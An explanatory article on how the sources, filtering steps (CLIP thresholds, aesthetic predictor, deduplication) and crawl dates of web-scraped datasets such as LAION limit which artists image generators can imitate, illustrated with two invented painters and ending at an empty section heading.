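# How the sources and dates of web-scraped image datasets such as LAION limit what image generators can imitate

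## What image-text datasets are and how image generators use them

Text-to-image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and the image tool in ChatGPT, turn a written description, called a prompt, into a new picture. They learn from very large collections of pictures with accompanying text, much of it gathered from the public web. Many of them respond to artists' names, so a prompt that includes "in the style of" and a painter's name may produce a picture with colours and brushwork similar to that painter's.

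However, a generator can imitate one living artist convincingly and produce only a generic picture for another, equally accomplished, whose career began a few years later. Much of this difference depends on which websites the training images came from, which images the dataset's makers discarded, and when they stopped collecting. A finished generator does not change when new pictures appear online, so an artist whose work appeared too late may be missing from it altogether. Imitation can also fail because the dataset contains too few of an artist's pictures, or contains them without the artist's name. Users do have ways to make a generator imitate an artist missing from its training data.

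Two invented painters will help. Ilse Varden has shown harbour scenes online since 2008. Joram Pell put his first work online in 2023.

A generator imitates an artist's style when it produces new images recognisably in her manner, such as a railway station, which Varden never painted, in her grey-green palette and heavy outlines. If it instead returns her *Harbour at Dusk* nearly line for line, it has copied a particular work. Copying requires that one picture to be in the training data, whereas learning her style requires a fair number of different Vardens, because the style is what they have in common. Developers do want their models to learn styles. Midjourney's disclosure for California, *AB2013 Documentation*, lists "artistic styles" among the things its choice of training data should enable the model to learn.

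### From a web page to an image-text pair

Say a gallery's web page shows *Harbour at Dusk*. In the code of the page, the picture takes up one line:

`<img src="harbour-dusk.jpg" alt="Harbour at Dusk, oil on canvas by Ilse Varden, 2016">`

The `src` part gives the location of the image file. The `alt` part is the alt-text, a description shown when the browser cannot display the image. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) explains that screen readers read this text aloud for visually impaired people and that search engines use it to index the page. The image and its alt-text form an image-text pair, and image generators learn from datasets of these pairs.

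The gallery's line includes the artist's name, but other sites may leave it out. A shop selling prints of the same painting might write "blue wall art for living room", and a blog might write nothing. Buschek and Thorp's *Models All The Way Down* reports that under 40% of images on the web have alt-text, and that site owners often write it more for search engines than for people. Sellers on the shopping platform Shopify, for instance, want their products to rank well on Google. A Varden painting captioned "blue wall art" can still teach a model something about harbours and wall art, but it doesn't help the model connect her style with her name.

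Collecting billions of such lines requires crawling the web, which means sending a program from page to page to record what it finds. LAION, the German non-profit behind the best-known open image-text datasets, used data from Common Crawl, another non-profit, which has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes the results roughly every month. Each release is a snapshot of part of the web at one time. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, recent snapshots contain about 3 billion web pages each. LAION's software picked out the images with alt-text, downloaded them from the sites that hosted them, and discarded most of the pairs in several filtering steps. The published dataset is a table of image addresses, texts and measurements, and doesn't include the images.

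So Varden's painting can be in the dataset only if the crawler reached a page showing it, that page had usable alt-text, and the image was still online when LAION's software tried to download it. Pell's pages cannot be in any snapshot from 2021, regardless of their alt-text.

### Embeddings and CLIP

Computers need some way of telling whether a text fits a picture. The usual one is to turn both into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds of them, that represents an image or a text in such a way that similar items get similar numbers. To compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$, researchers mostly use cosine similarity:

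$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it makes the result depend only on direction. The short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, so they point nearly the same way. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. The lowest possible value is −1.

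The CLIP model made this comparison practical for web pictures. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained it. CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings in the same space, so the embedding of a picture can be compared directly with the embedding of a sentence. The networks train on batches of $N$ image-text pairs. Each batch has $N^2$ possible matches between a picture and a text, and only $N$ of them are correct. Each training step adjusts both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the $N$ correct matches and lower that of the $N^2-N$ wrong ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each had more than a billion wrong matches.

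The CLIP score of an image-text pair is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the image and its embedding of the text. LAION used that score to decide which pairs to keep. Generators such as Stable Diffusion have also used CLIP's text encoder to encode prompts, so the data CLIP was trained on can affect both which images they are trained on and how they process prompts.

CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs that OpenAI collected from the web and did not release. To find them, Radford and colleagues used a list of 500,000 search queries and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. The list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They then added common word pairs, the titles of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, and entries from a dictionary database. The data therefore already favoured well-known people before LAION collected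 anything. Varden's full name was on the list if enough people looked up her article, but Pell had no article and no pictures online.

### How a generator learns from pairs

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step. Its method comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

1. An encoder compresses the picture. If it shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels square becomes a grid 64 by 64. This compressed version, the latent, keeps what matters to the eye and drops fine detail that viewers would not notice.
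2. The program adds random noise to the latent. How much depends on a randomly chosen step number $t$: at low steps the harbour is still visible, and at the highest there is practically nothing but noise.
3. A text encoder turns "Harbour at Dusk, oil on canvas by Ilse Varden, 2016" into embeddings.
4. The main network, the denoiser, receives the noisy latent, the step number and the text embeddings, and estimates the noise.
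5. The program compares the estimate with the noise it really added and adjusts the weights (the network's internal numbers) to make the error a little smaller.

Then comes the next pair. In symbols, training looks for weights that minimise

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y))\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent, $y$ the text, $\tau_\theta$ the text encoder and $\epsilon_\theta$ the denoiser's estimate. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over pictures, noise and steps.

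To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and runs the denoiser repeatedly, feeding in the embeddings of the user's prompt at each step. A decoder then expands the result into a full-size image.

Through this procedure, a model can learn an artist's style without a list of painters or an instruction to learn styles. If a few hundred of the noisy pictures have "Ilse Varden" in their text, and most of them show grey-green water and heavy outlines, a denoiser that uses the name will predict the noise slightly better than one that ignores it, so training favors using the name. Researchers have tried to measure the imitation threshold, which is the number of pictures it takes before a model starts to imitate someone on request.

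The image generator had nothing from which to learn Joram Pell's style. A prompt with his name in it still produces a picture, because the text encoder turns any string of letters into embeddings and the denoiser makes an image from them. The picture won't look like his work, except by luck or because the rest of the prompt describes his style in ordinary words. The user gets no error message, so it's easy to assume that the generator learned his style but imitates it poorly.

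### Several trained parts, several dates

A latent diffusion model has at least three trained parts: the autoencoder (an encoder that compresses pictures and a decoder that restores them), the text encoder, and the denoiser. These parts may be trained on different data, collected at different times. Rombach and colleagues list as an advantage of their design that developers can train the autoencoder once and reuse it for many generators. They trained the text encoder of their text-to-image model along with the denoiser, but a developer can also use an existing text encoder, which was trained on data its makers had already collected. Some generators have more than one text encoder. For example, *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor to the early Stable Diffusion models that adds a second one.

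An image generator's ability to imitate an artist by name depends mostly on its text encoder and denoiser. The denoiser must have been trained on the artist's pictures, and the text encoder must turn the name into a representation distinctive enough for the denoiser to use. The autoencoder receives no text, so it cannot link a style to a name, and its age probably makes little difference here.

These releases came within two years of each other. OpenAI released CLIP in early 2021. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) announced LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million English image-text pairs, in August 2021. LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion pairs, followed in 2022, as did Stable Diffusion, which its developers trained on subsets of LAION-5B.

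Some current generators are designed differently. According to the *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI built image generation directly into its multimodal model GPT-4o so that the image generator can draw on everything the larger model has learned. When such a system imitates an artist, the text about that artist in its training data may matter as well as the images, in which case the dates of that text matter too, not just those of the image-text pairs.

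### Nominal and effective cutoff

The nominal cutoff of a dataset is the date of its newest material. For LAION-400M that is 2021, since Schuhmann gives 2014 to 2021 as the years in which Common Crawl visited the pages. Developers sometimes state such a date for a finished model. Adobe gives September 2025 for its Firefly Image Model 5, which it released the following month. Google, in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), gives January 2025 for the Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes image models, and adds that it may update models after that date. An artist whose work appeared online mostly after the nominal cutoff is a later-active artist with respect to that dataset. Pell is one for LAION-400M, though not for Firefly Image Model 5. (Whether Adobe's collection contains any Pells is another matter.)

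A subject that appears before a dataset's nominal cutoff may still be barely represented in it. Suppose a third painter first exhibited in January 2021. She falls within the dates of LAION-400M, but perhaps six of her pictures had reached the web by the last crawl, and only two of those carried her name. In practice, she is as absent from the dataset as Pell. The effective cutoff is the earlier date after which a dataset holds too little on a subject for a model to learn it. Unlike the nominal cutoff, it varies by subject. It might be only slightly earlier than the nominal cutoff for an artist whose work spreads across the web suddenly, but could be years earlier for one who builds a following slowly.

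The term "effective cutoff" comes from work on language models, where it has a somewhat different meaning. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a given source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version of that source that the model matches best. They tested models on monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured which versions each model predicted most accurately. Models trained on the Pile dataset matched Wikipedia as of March 2020, the date of the copy the Pile contains. The RedPajama models matched versions from around 2019, even though their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

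Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to two causes. New Common Crawl releases contain a lot of old material, and the usual methods for removing duplicates miss near-identical versions of the same text. The first cause is also a concern for anyone dating an image dataset, because LAION drew on Common Crawl too. The size of the gap can't be applied to LAION, however, because nobody can infer an artist's presence in that dataset from how a language model predicts Wikipedia.

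*LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' stated training cutoffs with estimates from testing and finds gaps in later language models too. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the developer's date is August 2024, testing suggests cutoffs in February 2023 and May 2024, and the model's own answer is November 2023.

Outsiders often don't have even a stated cutoff date for the training data of the newest image generators. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers the training data in a single paragraph that gives no dataset names, image counts or cutoff. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Data Summary* reports more than 1 billion images but describes them only in general terms. LAION is still the case that outsiders can examine in detail, because it published the web address and text of every image-text pair it kept.

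## How LAION turned a web archive into a training set

LAION built LAION-400M and LAION-5B using much the same steps. Each step could exclude a painter's work, often for reasons unrelated to the work itself.

### From archive files to candidate pairs

Common Crawl publishes each snapshot in several formats. The WARC files contain the full code of every page, while the WAT files contain only metadata, including the page's links and image tags. LAION used the WAT files because, as Schuhmann explains, software can get through them much faster. Schuhmann and colleagues describe the steps for LAION-5B:

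1. The software picked out every IMG tag with alt-text and stored the image's address together with the text.
2. A language detector, CLD3, sorted the texts into English, other languages, and texts whose language it could not identify with confidence.
3. About 300 small cloud computers downloaded the images. Each one got through 10,000 addresses in 10 to 15 minutes.
4. The software dropped pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with images large enough to overload the system.
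5. It removed duplicates.
6. It computed a CLIP score for each remaining pair and discarded those below a threshold. For English text it used ViT-B/32, a small version of OpenAI's CLIP, and for all other text a multilingual version.

At that speed, 300 machines process roughly 290 to 430 million addresses a day, so 50 billion addresses take four to six months. This is roughly consistent with Schuhmann and colleagues, who date the work from September 2021 to January 2022. If Varden posted a painting in 2014 and took it down in 2019, LAION's software found a dead address, even though Common Crawl had recorded the page.

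*Demystifying CLIP Data* (2024) points out that the rule about short texts discards captions such as "dog". The rule also discards "Klee", "Goya" and "Dalí" when the name is the whole alt-text.

Language detection can also keep longer names out of the English data. Beaumont (2022), in *LAION-5B: A New Era of Open Large-Scale Multi-Modal Datasets*, notes that the texts with no identifiable language are often short, and that most of those are names of people and places. A picture whose entire alt-text is "Ilse Varden" is a very good example for teaching a model her style, but it could easily have been put in that group, whereas Stable Diffusion's developers started from the English group.

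### The CLIP threshold

For LAION-400M, the threshold was a CLIP score of 0.3. Schuhmann's team tried several values and had people judge how well the texts fitted the images. Scores of 0.28 or 0.29 also seemed fine in many cases, but the team chose 0.3 to be cautious. For LAION-5B, the team lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for everything else.

This step removed far more than any other that LAION reports. About 50 billion candidate pairs went in and 5.85 billion came out:

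$$\frac{5.85}{50}\approx 0.117$$

LAION kept about 12% of the image-text pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion have English text, 2.26 billion have text in one of more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion have text in no identifiable language.

In most of the pairs the filter kept, the caption matches the image. When LAION checked 3,456 pairs from LAION-400M by hand, it found only 3 bad captions. That check covered only pairs the filter kept, so it doesn't show how many good pairs the filter discarded. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that their small CLIP model probably discarded some high-quality pairs and let through some poor ones. OpenAI had not yet released the larger versions when they began.

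Buschek and Thorp found that 16% of LAION-5B, or 937 million pairs, scored within 0.01 of the minimum, so raising the minimum by that much would have removed them. The highest-scoring images mostly contained writing that repeated their alt-text. A poster for a Varden exhibition with her name in large letters may therefore have been more likely to get into the dataset than the paintings in the exhibition.

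The wording of a caption also affects whether an image passes the filter. CLIP can match "Harbour at Dusk, oil on canvas by Ilse Varden" to the painting because it has learned what harbours and oil paintings look like. With "Untitled No. 4, Ilse Varden", it can use only the name. The name raises the score if CLIP's own training data contained plenty of Varden's paintings; otherwise the pair probably fails. The filter therefore probably favoured artists whose work CLIP had already learned, though this is an inference from how CLIP works, and nobody measured it for LAION.

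### What the published table contains

LAION distributes a table with one row per pair. These are the fields in LAION-5B, with invented values for Varden's painting:

| Field | What it holds | *Harbour at Dusk* |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number for the pair | 4071882 |
| URL | The address of the image file | the gallery's address for harbour-dusk.jpg |
| TEXT | The alt-text | Harbour at Dusk, oil on canvas by Ilse Varden, 2016 |
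| WIDTH, HEIGHT | Image size in pixels | 900, 640 |
| LANGUAGE | Detected language, in the multilingual part only | (none) |
| similarity | CLIP score | 0.31 |
| pwatermark | Estimated probability of a watermark | 0.04 |
| punsafe | Estimated probability of unsafe content | 0.01 |

LAION-400M has similar fields, plus one for a Creative Commons licence where the software found one. Neither dataset has a field for the artist or the date of the picture. Varden's row includes "2016" only because the gallery typed it.

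LAION left out the images because of licensing, which Schuhmann cites for LAION-400M, and size, since Schuhmann and colleagues add that LAION-5B is too big for them to archive. Developers who train on LAION-5B must download the images again, which takes about a week with ten machines. If a gallery has deleted or replaced a file in the meantime, the developer gets nothing or a different picture under the old caption, so two developers who train on LAION-5B may not use exactly the same images.

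### Copies that survive deduplication

LAION removed duplicates with a Bloom filter, a compact record of the items already processed. The software converts each item into a few positions in a long row of bits and marks them. If all of a new item's positions are already marked, the software treats it as a repeat. The method needs very little memory, but it occasionally discards a new item.

LAION-400M treated two entries as duplicates only if both the image address and the alt-text matched. LAION-5B compared only the address, according to Beaumont's release post. This difference can determine whether a name stays in the dataset. Suppose a blog displays the gallery's image file from the gallery's own address, with the alt-text "lovely blue boats". LAION-400M could keep both the gallery's entry and the blog's, since their texts differ. LAION-5B could keep only one, so if the software reached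 the blog first, it dropped the gallery's entry and Varden's name with it.

Neither method compares the pictures themselves, so if forty websites each host a copy of *Harbour at Dusk*, the forty addresses produce forty candidate pairs. Schuhmann suggested using CLIP embeddings to find such copies, but left that to the dataset's users.

Reposting therefore helps an artist in two ways. A popular picture counts several times, and it also has several chances to get past the CLIP filter. Suppose every copy has the average 12% chance and the copies pass or fail independently. A picture at one address then has a 12% chance of getting in. For a picture at ten addresses, the chance that at least one copy gets in is

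$$1-(1-0.117)^{10}\approx 0.71$$

or about 71%. Real copies often share the same caption, so they aren't independent and the true advantage is smaller. Forty copies of one harbour also teach a model less about Varden's style than forty different harbours. But reposts take years to accumulate, so an artist who has been online since 2008 gains more from this than one who started in 2020.

### CommonPool and the audit of CLIP filtering

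LAION did not save the pairs it rejected, so nobody can examine them. A later dataset, CommonPool, makes this kind of check possible because its pairs had not been filtered with a CLIP threshold. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for a competition in which researchers test different ways of filtering the same data.

DataComp extracted about 88 billion distinct pairs of image address and alt-text from all Common Crawl snapshots between 2014 and 2022. After shuffling the list, the researchers tried to download about 40 billion images and got 16.8 billion. Filters for sexual and abusive content reduced this to 13.6 billion. Removing near-copies of images in their test sets left 13.1 billion, from which they took a random 12.8 billion. They then blurred the faces, which may have spoiled some painted portraits too. They provide a CLIP score with every pair but did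 not use the scores to select pairs.

About one in seven of the extracted image-text pairs ended up in CommonPool. Most of the rest were lost because their links were dead or because Gadre and colleagues never tried to download that half of the list, so a painter's absence from CommonPool may be due only to chance.

Gadre and colleagues then filtered the pool themselves, combining two methods, one of which uses CLIP scores, to produce their best dataset, DataComp-1B. It has 1.4 billion pairs, about 11% of the pool. A CLIP model trained on it got 79.2% on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories. The same model trained on LAION's English pairs with the same amount of computation got 73.1%. The main argument for strict filtering is that a smaller, cleaner dataset can produce a better model, as it did here. But the evidence comes from 38 tests of classifying and retrieving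 images, and a filter could probably discard most of the Vardens without lowering those scores.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) tested what a CLIP filter removes from the smallest version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million pairs. They scored the pairs with a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and kept the top 30% (3.84 million). They then compared pass rates, the share of each kind of pair that the filter kept.

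Pass rates differed most between languages and between kinds of website. In a sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were English, and 48% of those passed. Since the overall pass rate was 30%, this implies that roughly 20% of captions in other languages passed and that the English share rose from 35.5% to about 57%. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any website category, 20 percentage points above the next category, photography. Pinterest and WordPress supply many images but were not among the sites with the highest rates. Web domains from non-Western countries mostly had lower pass rates than Western ones. Newer addresses passed slightly more often than older ones.

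The filter also passed captions with words such as "gay" or "transgender" much less often than captions with other identity words. Among 11,000 images in which Amazon's face software found exactly one face, men outnumbered women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification" because groups that were already scarce lost a larger share of their pairs.

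These are correlations, and Hong and colleagues note that some groups' pictures may come from sites with worse alt-text, in which case a perfect filter would also remove more of them. The language result doesn't carry over directly to LAION-5B, because DataComp used an English-trained CLIP for every language, while LAION used a multilingual one, with a lower threshold, for text other than English. Still, the results suggest that pictures of a painter's work were more likely to pass LAION's filter if they came from English-language print shops with descriptive captions than if they came from a Thai gallery's site that gave only the titles.

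### From LAION-5B to Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's developers narrowed their selection from LAION-5B as training went on. Schuhmann and colleagues list four stages:

- 237,000 training steps on the English pairs, at 256 by 256 pixels
- 194,000 steps on a high-resolution subset, at 512 by 512
- 515,000 steps on an aesthetic subset, also at 512 by 512
- 390,000 more steps on the aesthetic subset, with the text withheld for 10% of the pictures

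(Withholding some text teaches the model to work without a prompt as well. The finished generator can then compare its estimates with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference to follow the prompt more closely.)

The last two stages, which used pictures that a program had picked for being attractive, made up 905,000 of the 1,336,000 steps, or about 68%. A Varden that was in LAION-5B but not in the aesthetic subset could contribute only to the earlier stages, mostly at low resolution.

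### The aesthetic predictor

The program that picked them is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which Schuhmann (2022) describes in *LAION-AESTHETICS*. It estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" It works from the picture's CLIP embedding, without the picture itself or the caption. If $e$ is the embedding, a list of 768 numbers, the score is

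$$s = w\cdot e + b$$

where $w$ is another list of 768 numbers and $b$ is a constant. Training consists of finding the $w$ and $b$ that best reproduce the ratings people gave. In effect, $w$ is a single direction in CLIP's embedding space, and the further a picture lies in that direction, the higher it scores. Schuhmann also tried more complicated models. Some of them predicted the ratings slightly better, but he preferred the images that the linear one put at the top.

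The first version of LAION's aesthetic predictor was trained on a few thousand ratings (LAION says 4,000, Schuhmann 5,000). The second was trained on three much larger collections: photographs from an online competition site, AI-generated images, and logos. It scored 1.2 billion of the 2.37 billion English pairs at 4.5 or higher and 600 million at 5 or higher. Only 12 million scored at least 6, and 625,000 at least 6.5. According to Schuhmann, the first Stable Diffusion model used the pairs that scored at least 5, about a quarter of the English pairs.

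Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, tested what the predictor favours. They ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art. It preferred realistic landscapes, city views and portraits. Only 177 of the museum's images reached 6.5, and they included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. No work from the museum's African, Egyptian or Islamic departments got that far. The differences between painters on WikiArt were just as large:

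| Artist | Works | Median score | Works at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 6.94 | 168 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 5.22 | 0 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0 |

Cortès and Blanchard painted Paris streets in a realistic manner, and Varden's harbours would probably have scored well. The predictor reduced the number of pictures by artists like Picasso, Warhol and Dalí in Stable Diffusion's training data but did not eliminate them. Picasso's median score is 5.51, so more than half of his works clear the threshold of 5, as do more than half of Warhol's and Dalí's. The losses are heavier among abstract paintings on WikiArt, which have a median of 4.94, so slightly more than half of them fail. Fifteen of the museum's nineteen departments also have a median below 5, although many of their images are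 photographs of objects such as armour and pots.

Taylor and colleagues found that researchers often use the stricter subset starting at 6.5 to fine-tune generators and test new training methods. About 52% of its images come from 25 web domains, including DeviantArt, Redbubble and Flickr, where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work.

The predictor's preferences probably come from its training data. About 60% of its training images are photographs from the competition site, dating from 2002 to 2012. Members scored each photograph as an entry on a set theme, and entries on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, but LAION's predictor treats all the scores as if they were on one scale. For the AI-generated images, 50 volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings, and 18 people rated the logos. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor "could be more accurately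 described as a measure of photorealism". They also warn that newer kinds of image may be underrepresented in its training data. Paintings in a style that became popular after 2012 might therefore score lower, even if they were online in time for LAION to collect them.

### What remains of the recipe in 2026

Parts of LAION's method are still in use. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor to its aesthetic predictor. NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Classifier*, a tool for selecting training images, is also a linear model on CLIP embeddings, and NVIDIA names LAION's predictor as its source. The LAION predictor was one of four scoring models that *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) audited in August. The original LAION-5B has been unavailable since December 2023, when LAION withdrew it after researchers found images of child sexual abuse in it. LAION later released a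 cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B.

Researchers have found replacements for the CLIP threshold. *Demystifying CLIP Data* presents MetaCLIP, which needs no CLIP model to choose the pairs. It looks for captions that contain an entry from a long list of words and phrases, a reconstruction of the search list behind OpenAI's CLIP. It then evens out the number of pairs per entry so that very common entries don't dominate, which reduces the share of pairs that name a very famous painter. A pair captioned "Untitled No. 4, Ilse Varden" can be kept if her name is on the list, however little CLIP has learned about her. If her name isn't on the list, the pair can be kept only if other words in the caption match an entry. Other researchers have trained networks to filter image-text pairs, and many developers now use recaptioning, which replaces the alt-text.

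It is mostly unknown how much of this data the newest commercial generators use. Taylor and colleagues note that Stability AI named LAION's datasets as the source for its early models, but in 2024 said only that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large used varied data, including synthetic data and data filtered from public sources.

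## How the pairs in a dataset can be dated

LAION's table has a row for *Harbour at Dusk*, but the only date in it is the "2016" that the gallery typed into the alt-text. Anyone can search the table for Varden's name, but the table doesn't show how late an artist could have started and still be included. Researchers have found ways to recover some of this information, though "the date of a picture" can mean at least four different things.

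### Four dates for one picture

Varden finished *Harbour at Dusk* in 2016. Suppose the gallery put it on its website in 2018, Common Crawl first recorded that page in 2020, and LAION's software downloaded the image in late 2021. Each of these four dates affects something different.

The date of the painting matters least, because a model can learn from a Rembrandt that a museum put online in 2019 just as well as from a picture painted that year. The upload date is the earliest that a crawler could find the picture. The date of the first crawl determines which snapshots can contain it. A dataset made from snapshots up to 2019 would not include *Harbour at Dusk*, which had been online for a year but had not yet been crawled.

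The download date matters because a pair's text dates from the crawl, but its picture dates from LAION's download. If the gallery reused the file name `harbour-dusk.jpg` for a different painting in early 2021, LAION scored how well the new painting matched the old caption. LAION then discarded the pictures, according to its *FAQ*.

Developers who train on the dataset download the images again, which adds a fifth date. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that CommonPool's users must also collect the images from the web themselves. CommonPool's table includes a hash of each image, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does, so users can detect replacements. LAION computed hashes for LAION-5B only in early 2023, about a year after it downloaded the images. A matching LAION-5B hash shows that a file hasn't changed since then, but not that it is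 the file LAION originally scored.

The crawl date can also be much later than the upload date. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, reported that the crawl of 23 July to 6 August 2021 contained 3.15 billion web pages, of which 1 billion had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before. The other two thirds or so were repeat visits. Some of the 1 billion pages that were new to the crawler may already have been online for ten years.

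### What LAION's own documents establish

Schuhmann gives 2014 to 2021 as the crawl years for LAION-400M, but according to the same post, the work began with "the oldest WAT files from 2013". Common Crawl did publish WAT files for a crawl that it started in the 20th week of 2013. Either 2014 is slightly wrong or the 2013 files contributed nothing to the final dataset, and it is unclear from the post which is true. For an artist who became active later, only the end of the range matters.

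LAION's internal copy, which contained the images, also had EXIF data, which the published table lacks. Cameras write this data into image files, and it often includes when the photo was taken. For a painting, that would be when someone photographed it.

The order in which LAION processed the archive doesn't date the pairs either. Its workers at first processed the files from oldest to newest, but neighbouring jobs kept requesting the same images, so LAION shuffled the jobs. After that, the duplicate filter kept whichever copy of a pair the workers reached first. A pair that Common Crawl recorded in 2015, 2017 and 2019 could have entered the dataset from any of the three crawls.

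LAION-5B is harder to date because neither its paper nor its datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origins, lists the crawls it drew on. In the datasheet, Schuhmann and colleagues state that LAION did the filtering from September 2021 to January 2022 and that it is "impossible to know for certain how far back the data stretches". The guide to LAION's processing code, *cah prepro*, describes a central server that tracked volunteers' machines as they worked through small chunks of Common Crawl, but it doesn't name the crawls either.

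In its announcement of Re-LAION-5B, LAION (2024) describes the original dataset as based on Common Crawl data "up to Sep 2022", which can't be correct because LAION released that dataset on 31 March 2022. The writer may have meant September 2021, when the filtering began, but that is a guess. The exact crawls remain uncertain, so it is safest to say only that LAION-5B contains nothing crawled after January 2022 and that its nominal cutoff probably falls in the second half of 2021.

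### Recovering dates from the archive

Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *TIC-CLIP*, found a way to date the pairs in CommonPool. The researchers, at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, mainly wanted to know how to keep CLIP models up to date cheaply, and for that they needed training data sorted by time. They worked as follows:

1. They went through Common Crawl's files again, extracted the image addresses and alt-texts as CommonPool's makers had done, and noted which crawl each one came from.
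2. They matched the results to the 12.8 billion pairs in CommonPool. This lost about 0.1 billion pairs whose images were no longer online.
3. Where a pair occurred in several crawls, they kept only the earliest.

The date of a pair $p$ is then

$$t(p)=\min\{c : p\in S_c\}$$

where $S_c$ is the set of pairs found in the crawl of month $c$. The result, TiC-DataComp, has a month for every pair, from 2014 to 2022.

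Garg and colleagues wanted to use crawl dates as a proxy for upload dates, so they compared the two for 10,000 Flickr images from their dataset. Flickr, a photo-sharing site, provides the exact upload time of each picture through its API. They found a clear correlation and concluded that the crawl date is noisy but on average a reasonable proxy for the upload date.

That is encouraging, but Flickr is one very large website. A crawler may visit a painter's own site far less often, and nobody has run the same check on sites of that kind. The errors also lean in one direction, because a crawler can't record a page before it exists. Varden's first pictures went online in 2008, but the earliest date that TiC-DataComp could give them is 2014. If her gallery redesigned its site in 2019 and changed the image addresses or rewrote the alt-texts, the old paintings became new pairs with new dates. The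 same happens when a print shop posts a copy. (The reverse error, an early date on a later picture, needs someone to replace an image without changing its address or text.)

Datasets taken from a single platform often avoid the problem. Garg and colleagues also used YFCC, a set of Flickr pictures, and RedCaps, a set of Reddit pictures, both of which came with the time each picture was posted. LAION's pairs have no posting times, but the earliest-crawl method should work for them too, since LAION published their addresses and texts. Someone would have to search the archive again, or look for LAION's pairs among those that Garg and colleagues have already dated and released.

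### Which years the pairs come from

Garg and colleagues counted the pairs by year, both in the full pool and after what they call basic filtering, which checks only the caption's language and length and the image's size and shape. The last column shows the share of each year's pairs that passed, calculated from their counts.

| Year of first crawl | Pairs (millions) | Share of total | After basic filter (millions) | Share kept |
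|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 245 | 2.0% | 53 | 22% |
| 2015 | 176 | 1.4% | 51 | 29% |
| 2016 | 666 | 5.5% | 133 | 20% |
| 2017 | 1,906 | 15.7% | 400 | 21% |
| 2018 | 1,878 | 15.5% | 501 | 27% |
| 2019 | 2,016 | 16.6% | 520 | 26% |
| 2020 | 1,779 | 14.6% | 417 | 23% |
| 2021 | 2,044 | 16.8% | 494 | 24% |
| 2022 | 1,442 | 11.9% | 372 | 26% |

The yearly counts add up to about 12.15 billion pairs, but the paper's text gives 12.7 billion. The researchers set aside only about 300,000 pairs for their retrieval tests, far too few to explain the difference. The missing 550 million or so are about 4% of the dataset, so the general pattern should hold, but the count for a single year could be noticeably off.

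About 57% of the pairs had first appeared in a crawl by the end of 2019, three years before the pool's nominal cutoff. Crawls pick up pictures some time after they are uploaded, so the typical picture is even older. Some pictures posted in late 2022 may not have appeared in a crawl until 2023, too late for this pool, so the low count for 2022 doesn't mean that people posted fewer pictures that year. The small counts for 2014 to 2016 probably have several causes, one being that CommonPool's makers could include only images whose links still worked when they tried to download them, and older links had had longer to fail.

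Current methods of estimating a picture's date from the image itself are far too imprecise to help with pages that the crawler reached late. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models* (2026) used embeddings from CLIP and two similar models to estimate when artworks were made, and found average errors of 66 to 71 years. *A Matter of Time* (2025) cites earlier work in which an open version of CLIP tended to date photographs from 1950 to 1999 too early. Neither approach could distinguish a painting made in 2019 from one made in 2023. Even a perfect estimate would give only the date of the painting, and a Varden painted in 2016 may have gone online in any year since.

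### The age bias of CLIP filters

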